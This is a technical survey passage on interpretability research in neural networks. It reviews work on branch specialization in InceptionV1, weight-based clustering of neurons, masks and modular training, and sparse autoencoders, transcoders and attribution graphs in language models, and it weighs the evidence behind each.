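| mixed4e, 5×5 | 128 of 832 | Features of particular species |
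| mixed4d, 1×1 | 112 of 528 | Colours |

The first row matches what Voss and colleagues had suspected about mixed4a. From mixed4b onwards, Bozoukov sees a progression from animals in particular positions to general animal features and then to particular species. The paper's abstract mentions one 1×1 branch, but its introduction names two, in mixed4a and mixed4d. The paper graphs where the latents lie only for the mixed4d branch.

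Bozoukov claims more broadly that similar features stay in branches with the same kernel size from layer to layer. One piece of evidence is a chain of latents running through three blocks. To get from one latent to the next, Bozoukov ablated the activation vector most closely related to the first latent, found the activation vector in the next layer that changed most, and chose the latent whose direction best matched that vector.

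The chain starts in mixed4b with latents for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both lead to a latent for animal faces in mixed4c. That latent leads to three in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. According to Bozoukov, all of these latents lie mainly in the 5×5 branches.

The other evidence comes from UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together where possible. In the plots for the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, the animal latents formed similar rings around the other latents.

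### How much the examples can support

Bozoukov does not offer a full catalogue but argues that the examples are enough to show a general trend. The paper does not explain how Bozoukov chose them. The five dictionaries have 16 latents per neuron, or about 46,000 in total, so a few striking cases could come from almost any distribution.

If every latent in mixed4b used only one neuron and features were scattered over the branches at random, about 1,024 of the 8,192 latents would lie entirely within the 5×5 branch, which has an eighth of the neurons. Many of these would probably detect animals, since more than a hundred of ImageNet's thousand classes are dog breeds. Selecting the activations with the largest norms may increase the number of animal detectors by favouring the main object in each picture over its background.

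Testing whether the 5×5 branch specializes in animals would require comparing how common animal latents are there and elsewhere in the layer. Bozoukov reports no such count for any of the five blocks.

The percentages also need a baseline. In the chain described above, the mixed4c latent has around 40% of its norm in the 5×5 branch, which Bozoukov treats as specialized. A latent with equal weights on all 512 neurons of mixed4c would have 12.5% (64/512) of its squared norm in that branch, but the norm of its 5×5 slice would be about 35% (√0.125) of the norm of the whole column.

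The paper does not specify whether the 40% is a share of the squared norm or a ratio of norms. In the first case, the latent is more than three times as concentrated as an even spread, and in the second it is barely more concentrated than one. The same uncertainty applies to the animal-part latents of mixed4d, which score between 0.4 and 0.6.

Even the equal-weight baseline is rough, because latents will tend to have larger decoder weights in a branch whose neurons typically produce larger activations, whatever the latents detect. Comparing each latent's share of decoder weight in a branch with the average share over all latents in the layer would account for this.

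The chain of latents has a different weakness. The branches rejoin after every block, so the 5×5 branch of mixed4c takes input from every branch of mixed4b, and a connection between two 5×5 branches is unsurprising. It would support the claim only if such connections were stronger or more common than those between branches of different kernel sizes, and Bozoukov does not compare them. Ablating an activation vector also removes every latent active at that position, up to 32 of them, so the effect is hard to attribute to any one latent.

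The maps also call for caution. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) used UMAP to map an ordinary dictionary for the whole of mixed3b. The map showed structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but did not clearly separate one family from another. The families separated much better with a different kind of dictionary, which learned each latent jointly from 32 rotated and reflected versions of the same image. Similar rings on two maps of ordinary dictionaries are therefore weak evidence that two branches specialize in the same thing, especially without maps of other branches for comparison.

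The broader claim also fits the earlier blocks poorly. The colour detectors counted in *Branch Specialization* were in a 5×5 branch, whereas Bozoukov finds colour in the 1×1 branch of mixed4d. Across successive blocks, the features in the 5×5 branches change from colour to curves, then to complex shapes, then to animals. At most, the evidence suggests that animal features tend to occur in the 5×5 branches from mixed4b to mixed4e.

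The pooling branch would be a useful control, but Bozoukov did not use it. This branch pools neighbouring activations before applying a 1×1 kernel, and in each of those four blocks it has exactly as many neurons as the 5×5 branch. If animal latents were common in the 5×5 branch but rare in the pooling branch, the small size of the 5×5 branch could not explain the difference.

### Location without the computation

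Accurately locating a feature in a branch does not explain how the network computes it. If a mixed4b latent for animals facing left lay 99% in the 5×5 branch, we would know that its input had passed through the branch's 24-channel bottleneck and then through 5×5 kernels. We would not know, for example, whether the network detects a head to the left of a body or the outline of a muzzle pointing left, because the latent could have the same decoder column in both cases.

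To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to trace the weights back through the bottleneck to the features of mixed4a. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did similar work on InceptionV1's curve neurons, working out the curve-detection algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilding it as an artificial network that people could interpret. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov gives a comparable account of a latent. The encoder and decoder weights belong to the autoencoder, so reading them does not show what InceptionV1's own kernels do.

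Knowing a feature's location also doesn't tell us what later layers do with it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes this point about language models, noting that earlier work usually identifies a feature with its decoder direction alone. The paper multiplies that direction by the weights of the next attention layer to find how the layer would use it. A feature can influence where attention goes without being tied to any recognisable word.

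In InceptionV1, the slice with the largest norm may not have the largest effect on the next block. The earlier latent has a first slice with norm 0.9 and a second with norm 0.1. If a neuron in the next block has a weight of 0.1 along the direction of the first slice and 2 along the direction of the second, the slices contribute 0.09 and 0.2 to its input. The second branch then has more than twice the effect of the first, with only about 1% of the squared norm.

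## Clusters of neurons found from a network's weights

Most networks have no branches, so it is hard to tell from their architecture where to divide them. Training may still leave some neurons strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the rest. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan, Hod and colleagues devised a way to look for such groups. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues applied it to larger networks and tried to make the groups more distinct.

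### The normalized cut

The method treats a network as a graph, a set of nodes with edges between them. Every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the final outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. The method doesn't use the biases or need any images.

The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges. The volume of a group X, written vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees, and W(X) is the total weight of the edges that leave the group. For a division into k groups, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

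n-cut = W(X_1)/vol(X_1) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k).

Each fraction is the share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group, so self-contained groups give a low n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share.

In a chain of four neurons, a–b–c–d, with edge weights ab = 1, bc = 0.1 and cd = 1, the neurons' degrees are 1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.

| Division | Calculation | n-cut | Average share leaving a group |
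|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.1 | 0.095 | 5% |
| {a} and {b, c, d} | 1/1 + 1/3.2 | 1.31 | 66% |
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 2.1/2.1 + 2.1/2.1 | 2 | 100% |

The division in the top row cuts only the weak edge, while the one in the bottom row cuts every edge and so gets the highest possible score for two groups. The middle row shows why the formula divides by volume. A neuron alone in its group has no edges within that group, so its fraction is always 1, however weak its edges are. Without dividing by volume, the cut with the lowest total weight would often split off one weakly connected neuron.

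### Spectral clustering

There are seven ways to split four neurons into two groups, and the number roughly doubles with each extra neuron. No known method finds the best division of a large graph in a reasonable time, so Filan and his co-authors used a standard approximation called spectral clustering.

1. Put the edge weights in a table A and the degrees on the diagonal of a table D, and form the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A). Applied to a list with one number per neuron, it returns each neuron's number minus the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
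2. Find the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list that the Laplacian only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, each neuron's number is close to the average of its neighbours', so the numbers change little across strong edges.
3. Each neuron now has k numbers, one from each eigenvector. Use them as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
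4. Group neurons that lie close together, using the k-means algorithm. It places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

For the chain with k = 2, one eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1). Its eigenvalue is 0 because every neuron has the same value as its neighbours. The other eigenvector is (1, 0.91, −0.91, −1), with eigenvalue 0.09. It puts a and b close together at one end and c and d at the other, so k-means recovers the best division.

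### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Any network with uneven weights has some division with a fairly low n-cut, so the score means little without a comparison. Filan, Hod and colleagues trained small networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, pruned 90% of the weights, and divided each network into four groups. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and ran the clustering again, 320 times per network. Shuffling keeps the same weights in each layer but removes their learned arrangement.

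They trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. They trained ten more on each with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training.

| Images | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
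| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

Without dropout, every Fashion-MNIST network and about two-thirds of the MNIST networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions. Only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks was, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. The effect of dropout was unexpected, because dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few others and so might have blurred the groups.

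Even where the networks were reliably more modular than their shuffled versions, the difference was small. On Fashion-MNIST without dropout, an average of 47% of a group's connection weight led out of the group, against 50% after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The result also depends on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues divided the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks into only two groups, none of the 40 networks was more modular than all its shuffled versions.

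The 2020 paper also tested networks trained on images of random pixels with random labels. Networks that failed to learn the labels were about as clusterable as their shuffles. When the set was small enough for a network to memorize, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than their shuffles, by about as much as the Fashion-MNIST networks had been. The clusters therefore seem to come from learning and not from the training procedure alone. But random pixels with random labels contain no sub-task that a person could name, so a network can form clusters without dividing its task into recognizable parts.

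### Larger image models

The 2021 paper used twelve groups and, for most networks, 50 shuffles. Fully connected networks again beat all their shuffles when trained without a penalty on large weights. Small convolutional networks did much worse, and after pruning, none of the 40 networks tested beat all its shuffles. A medium-sized VGG convolutional network reliably beat all its shuffles on CIFAR-10 only with both dropout and pruning.

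The results were more consistent for six large models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. Each was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions, although the margins were again small. In VGG-16, an average of 65% of a group's connection weight was on connections to neurons outside the group, compared with 68% after shuffling. In ResNet-50, the figures were 34.4% and 34.9%.

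Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, had the lowest n-cut of the six. Filan and colleagues attribute this to its modular architecture. Its shuffled versions, which keep the same architecture, scored almost as low, with 24.5% of the weight leaving a group compared with 24.2% in the trained model. The low score therefore comes much more from the branches its designers built in than from training.

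Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network can compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on images of two half-width digits side by side. In one task, the network had to give the last digit of the two digits' sum, so it could process each half separately before combining the results. In the other, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. All five pruned networks trained on the addition task were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, compared with three of five on the naming task.

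Filan and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines, and its n-cut fell between those of networks trained on either alone. If different regions of a network handled different kinds of input, the mixture should have made it more clusterable than both. They doubt how far a result with such artificial pictures generalizes.

### Testing what the clusters do

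A low n-cut identifies modules only in the structural sense. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether clusters are also functional modules. It split clusters from several image classifiers by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

The lesion test cut all connections into and out of a group and measured how far accuracy fell, overall and for each class. A large overall fall means the group is important. A fall concentrated in a few classes suggests that its neurons work together on those classes. The visualization test synthesized an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly activate the whole group, the neurons probably respond to related features.

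They summarized each comparison in two ways. The Fisher statistic is about 0.98 if the clusters rank no higher than random groups would, and it rises when unusually many rank near the top. The effect measure compares the typical cluster with the average random group. It runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means no difference. The table gives results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network.

| Network | Overall damage: Fisher statistic | Overall damage: effect | Class-specific damage: effect | Visualization: Fisher statistic |
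|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.72 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

In VGG-16, removing a typical cluster did roughly one and a half times as much damage as removing a random group. In the CIFAR-10 network, it did only about half as much damage as removing a random group, even though the Fisher statistic was above 0.98. The clustering of the CIFAR-10 network found a few very important groups among many unimportant ones.

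The clusters were generally coherent in the visualization test. Removing one tended to spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing a random group of neurons did. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks that do not correspond to particular classes. This would fit a network whose early and middle layers detect features, such as textures, that many classes share.

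Clusters based on correlations between activations, which require running the network on data, did no better overall than clusters based on weights. The weights alone are therefore enough to pick out groups worth examining. Hod and colleagues present their tests as a way to screen for interesting groups, and the tests do not show what any group does. A cluster might also be important simply because its neurons have unusually large weights. Comparing it with random groups matched only for size and layer would not rule this out.

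### Masks over individual weights

Clustering puts each neuron in one group, but a neuron can take part in two computations through different weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that neurons can be mere "wires" and that the weights do the computing. They therefore chose a function first, then looked for the module of weights that performs it.

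One way to find a module is to train a network on a whole task, freeze its weights, and then learn a mask that keeps or removes each weight. The mask is trained on one part of the task, with a penalty for keeping weights. The weights it keeps are the module for that part. The mask cannot rescale a weight, because rescaling could change the function that the network computes.

Csordás and colleagues looked for specialization, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and module reuse, where it applies the same weights each time it performs the same function.

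To test for specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input selected the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialization. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

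To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues gave a network four numbers and asked for a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A designer would build one adder and use it twice. For each sum, they learned a mask that picked out the weights the sum needed, then inverted the mask to remove exactly those weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps.

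| Network | Weights removed | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None | 100 | 100 |
| Fully connected | Those needed for a + b | 20 | 94 |
| Fully connected | Those needed for c + d | 92 | 21 |
| LSTM | None | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM | Those needed for a + b | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | Those needed for c + d | 99 | 2 |

Each network had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights. It could have used the same weights for both sums, because the researchers gave the fully connected network only one pair of numbers at a time, and the LSTM could compute the two sums at different steps. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing is hard to learn because ordinary weights have to move data to the right place and transform it at the same time.

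Duplication of this kind complicates explaining a network by its modules. A researcher who removed the adder for a + b would leave the network's other adder intact. Copies of the same function could also follow different rules outside the training data, so an explanation of one might not apply to the other.

Csordás and colleagues also found class-specific weights in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They learned a mask on images of every class except one and used it to remove the weights that only the missing class needed. Accuracy on that class fell sharply, while accuracy on the others barely changed. With the airplane weights removed, the networks tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which often appear against a blue background.

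This is consistent with the finding that clusters of neurons are not specialized by class. A mask can divide a single neuron's weights between classes. Csordás and colleagues also searched for class-specific weights directly, whereas Hod and colleagues clustered neurons without using the labels.

A mask can, however, create an ability that the network did not already use. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers found subnetworks that performed tasks well inside a network with fixed random weights. A mask that solves a task is therefore weak evidence that the trained network solved it in the same way. The inverted masks give stronger evidence because they show what the network loses.

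### Changing the axes before clustering

Clustering neurons can also fail because features need not line up with neurons. Suppose two neurons each carry one feature, and the next layer represents the same two features along directions at 45 degrees to its two neurons. Ignoring the nonlinear function, the weights into one of these neurons are 0.71 and 0.71, and the weights into the other are 0.71 and −0.71. All four weights have the same absolute value, so the best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1, with half of each group's connection weight leaving it. If each neuron in the next layer carried one feature, the two features would not interact and the n-cut would be 0.

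Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to find such axes before looking for modules. A layer may have more features than neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, in which case there are too few axes for each feature to have its own. Or it may have no more features than neurons, but represent them along directions that don't match individual neurons. They tested the second possibility because it is simpler.

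Their method finds a new set of axes for each layer, the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), and then builds a graph from it.

1. Run the network on many inputs and find each layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. Drop directions with almost no variation and rescale the rest so that all vary equally.
2. Start at the last layer and work backwards. For every input, calculate how much a small change along each direction would alter each feature of the next layer. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
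3. Apply a singular value decomposition to the Jacobians from all inputs, and rotate the axes to match the resulting singular vectors. Drop directions that do not affect the next layer, and scale the others by how much they do.
4. Measure how strongly each feature influences each feature of the next layer, average this over the inputs, and use the results as the edges of a graph. Then cluster the graph.

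The graph therefore depends on what the network does with real inputs, unlike a graph of raw weights. The rotation in step 3 is meant to make each feature interact with as few others as possible, but Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved that it always does.

The method partly worked on five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks solve this task by representing the numbers as waves of several frequencies, so ideally there would be one module for each frequency. The modules mostly separated the frequencies in one network, but the researchers had selected it as their clearest example and tuned the clustering for it. The separation was less clear in the other four, and the researchers conclude that the clustering does not reliably find such modules.

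In small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, the method isolated a single direction in each layer for telling animals from vehicles. Principal components alone spread this distinction over several directions. To check the result, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for its true category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, as expected if the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

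The method failed on two language models, GPT2-small and the much smaller TinyStories-1M. The researchers could interpret the first four directions in GPT2-small, which track a word's position in the text, but could make little sense of a random selection of the others. They could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions before the model's loss rose by 0.1, but they could remove nearly as many using ordinary principal components. Interactions across the attention and feed-forward layers remained too dense to interpret. The researchers judged, subjectively, that sparse autoencoders gave more interpretable features.

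This failure would be expected if language models have more features than neurons, but it does not establish that they do, because suitable axes might exist that this procedure fails to find. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) continues the search for modules that appear only after a rotation or another reversible change of axes. Other researchers have abandoned both neurons and rotated axes, and instead group the latents of a dictionary or split the weight matrices into small pieces.

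### Training a network to have modules

Researchers can also train a network to form modules, instead of searching for them after training. Filan and colleagues penalized the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian during training. A graph with small eigenvalues divides easily, as with the chain's value of 0.09, so reducing them should lower the n-cut.

They tried the penalty on small networks trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. With pruning, the penalty reduced the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and seven of ten networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles, compared with four without it. Accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the trained networks were on average less clusterable than their own shuffles. The penalty had changed the distribution of the weights more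 than it had arranged them into groups.

A method that needed less computation worked better. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag, and weakened the rest. They then trained the network as usual. On full-size MNIST images with pruning, this reduced the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75, while accuracy stayed at about 98%. The method was much less effective in convolutional networks.

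Another approach gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) applies this to simple tasks such as evaluating formulas. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and adds a method for finding the resulting modules.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues specify the clusters directly. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into k equal blocks and define clusterability as

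C = (sum of squared weights within matching blocks) / (sum of all squared weights).

With k clusters, random weights score about 1/k. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best two clusters they could find scored only 0.6, against 0.5 for random weights, so they describe ordinary networks as highly enmeshed. This agrees with the small margins that Filan and colleagues found, even though the title of their 2020 paper calls pruned networks "surprisingly modular". That title is based on comparing a network with shuffled versions of itself, whereas "highly enmeshed" is about whether a person could study the network's parts separately.

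During training, they reward the network for a high C as well as for correct answers. They assign neighbouring neurons to the same block, because any block can learn any job. They therefore set the groups in advance, as a designer of branches does.

A small transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly while its clusters became completely separate. Golechha and colleagues also ran a CIFAR-10 network with only one of its four clusters switched on, and then with only that one switched off. One cluster was enough to recognize deer, and the network could not recognize them without it. The same was true of another cluster for trucks. A third handled ships and also helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. Running one cluster alone tests whether it works independently of the others, which Rossigneux and Haroun's groups did not do when all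 of them stayed active during training.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT2-small on Wikipedia text, rewarding separation between clusters of neurons in its feed-forward layers. One or two of the four clusters were then enough to predict the next word correctly in most cases, whereas an ordinary fine-tuned model often needed three or four. They increased the separation in each layer only until performance began to suffer, so the loss of accuracy was small. This limited how separate the clusters could become, and the output matrices of the feed-forward layers could usually be separated less than the input matrices.

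Golechha and colleagues also claim that modular training makes circuits smaller. To find the circuit for a class, they repeatedly remove connections that do not contribute to recognizing it, and the effective circuit size is the fraction of the model's parameters that remain. They report smaller circuits on CIFAR-10 but did not measure larger models because the pruning takes a lot of computation. An earlier paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), made the same claim with a similar training method. Golechha withdrew it in July 2025, after the longer paper appeared.

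Some of this reduction follows from the training. If a layer has four equal clusters that do not interact, three-quarters of its weights are close to zero, and pruning can remove them for every class. So the circuit for deer could shrink without becoming simpler. A better comparison would count only the weights that the modular network still uses.

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, build the separation into a language model's architecture. They split the residual stream into a token stream and a context stream. Attention layers write only to the token stream, and feed-forward layers write only to the context stream, but most components still read the sum of both. They also restrict what attention heads can exchange. The strictest version isolates each head's channel when the model moves content or processes it in the feed-forward layers. An intermediate version, Kronecker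 mixing, lets heads exchange whole channels in adjustable proportions. With six heads, this takes a table of 36 numbers instead of the 266,256 weights of an ordinary matrix.

They trained small models, with fewer than 30 million parameters, on school teaching materials. Lower loss is better.

| Exchange between heads | Loss on new text | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | none |
| Kronecker mixing in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
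| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or feed-forward layers | 2.62 | 7.9% |

A loss of 2.42 corresponds to choosing among about 11 equally likely next tokens, and a loss of 2.62 to choosing among nearly 14. This difference understates the full increase in loss, because even the unrestricted model in this comparison has two streams. In a separate experiment with Kronecker mixing, splitting the stream raised the loss by about 3%, from 2.58 to 2.67.

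To check that the streams do different work, Kerce and Fox removed each in turn from a trained model. The loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream. Both streams therefore matter, but the total loss does not show which kinds of prediction got worse. They also found that heads attended to more distinct sets of words as the number of heads rose from 4 to 16. This does not show that the heads are functional modules, because two heads can attend to different words and still perform the same function.

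## Feature dictionaries for language models

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues could not find readable modules in GPT2-small and judged that sparse autoencoders gave more interpretable features. Much of the case for dictionaries in language models comes from Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of a far smaller model.

### The one-layer transformer

Their model had one attention layer and one feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. In such a shallow model, a latent acts on the output almost directly, so multiplying its dictionary direction by the output weights shows roughly how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token (a word or part of one). The researchers recorded 8 billion activation vectors from the feed-forward layer and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on them. They studied the dictionary with 4,096 latents most closely.

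One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron is this specific to Arabic script. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. The latent misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on the prefix meaning "the", where a different latent was active.

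An autoencoder is trained only on activations, so a latent could capture a pattern in the text that the model never uses. To rule this out, Bricken and colleagues subtracted the latent's contribution while the model ran, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens became worse. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value. The model then generated text that matched the latent's interpretation instead of continuing the count.

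The researchers had picked this latent because it was easy to check. To assess typical latents, one of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning in its strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the researchers considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated test, the language model Claude used descriptions of latents and neurons to judge which next tokens each one favoured. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

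The dictionary captured only part of what the layer does. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's improvement to its predictions. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%.

Others soon applied the method to much larger models. According to Shi and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and described latents for deception, flattery and vulnerabilities in code. They still expected a full inventory to be orders of magnitude larger. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, required more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

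### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Where a sparse autoencoder describes only activations, a transcoder learns the step from a layer's input x to its output y:

z = ReLU(W_in x + b_in), y ≈ W_out z + b_out.

The loss is the same as a sparse autoencoder's, except that it measures the error on y instead of x. Each transcoder latent detects one direction in the layer's input and adds another to the layer's output, so researchers can trace a computation through the latents instead of the layer's neurons.

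In a deep model, a separate transcoder for every layer can be wasteful. Features persist in the residual stream, so the transcoders for later layers may each learn the same one again. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting a latent read from the stream at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

y_3 ≈ W_(1→3) z_1 + W_(2→3) z_2 + W_(3→3) z_3,

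where z_1 holds the latents that read at layer 1, and W_(1→3) holds the directions they write at layer 3. Shi and colleagues describe an example in which such latents replaced a chain of seven steps.

The example comes from Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs. An attribution graph traces how a model reached its output on one prompt.

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns (which positions each head took information from), the factors by which it rescaled the residual stream, and the output of every feed-forward layer.
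2. Replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder's latents, keeping the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and position, add the difference between the recorded output and the transcoder's prediction. This correction is an error node. With these corrections, the substitute model matches the original exactly on this prompt.
4. Draw the input tokens, active latents, error nodes and possible outputs as nodes, and calculate how much each contributes to later ones.

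The last step is simple because everything between one latent and the next is now linear. If an earlier latent has a value of 2, and each unit of it adds 0.4 along a later latent's input direction, the edge between them is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A latent that is inactive on this prompt contributes nothing, so its interference weights do not appear in the graph, though they still make it harder to describe the model as a whole.

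The error nodes supply whatever the latents miss, so the exact match is not evidence that the latents explain the model. A better measure is the share of influence that travels from input to output without passing through an error node. Shi and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, this share was 61% for a cross-layer transcoder with ten million latents and 37% for single-layer transcoders of the same total size. Some of this gain may come from the cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer chances to pass through an error node. A score based on individual edges rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

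*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a harder test from the same work. When transcoder reconstructions completely replaced the feed-forward layers, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also don't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

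Even an accurate transcoder can describe a computation unhelpfully. In one example of addition, researchers reported a transcoder with a separate latent for each sum, like the entries of a lookup table. If the layer adds by a more general rule, a graph of such latents would hide that rule. The researchers have proposed replacing the latents with small linear maps, a few of which are active on any given input, but they describe the work as preliminary.

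### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting appeared in the 2023 study. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one favoured letters and another favoured digits. The third, which at first puzzled the researchers, responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

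Bricken and colleagues do not regard this as a serious defect. They conjecture that a model has clusters of similar features, which a small dictionary summarizes and a larger one separates. The base64 latents support this conjecture, because the distinction between letters and digits affects what the model should predict. The model's vocabulary merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The digit latent therefore gives digits a much lower score as the next token.

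Training can also split a feature that has no finer parts. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial test on data made up of two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two. In GPT-2 small, at least ten latents shared a single yes-or-no property about the order of two names. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no evident meaning, and the survey found no study showing that these latents have different functions.

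In absorption, a latent for a general feature fails to activate where a more specific latent is active. This follows from the sparsity penalty. Let the unit vectors w1 and w2 be the perpendicular directions for "starts with S" and the word "short", respectively. Since "short" starts with S, the second feature never occurs without the first.

| Word | Activation | Latents that match the features | Latents after absorption |
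|---|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S | w1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "short" | w1 + w2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the last column, the first latent reads the direction w1 − w2, so it is zero on "short", and the second latent writes w1 + w2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but on "short" the latents sum to 2 without absorption and 1 with it, so the penalty favours absorption. This is still true if the dictionary's columns are fixed at length one, because the second latent would then have to be √2, or about 1.41, which is less than 2. The two features' directions are orthogonal, so absorption can occur without superposition.

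Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues, who derived this result, also found an example in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word was active. Ablating the word's latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 units of score, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the word's latent. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates on this spelling task reached about 35%, although the figure depends on thresholds set by hand.

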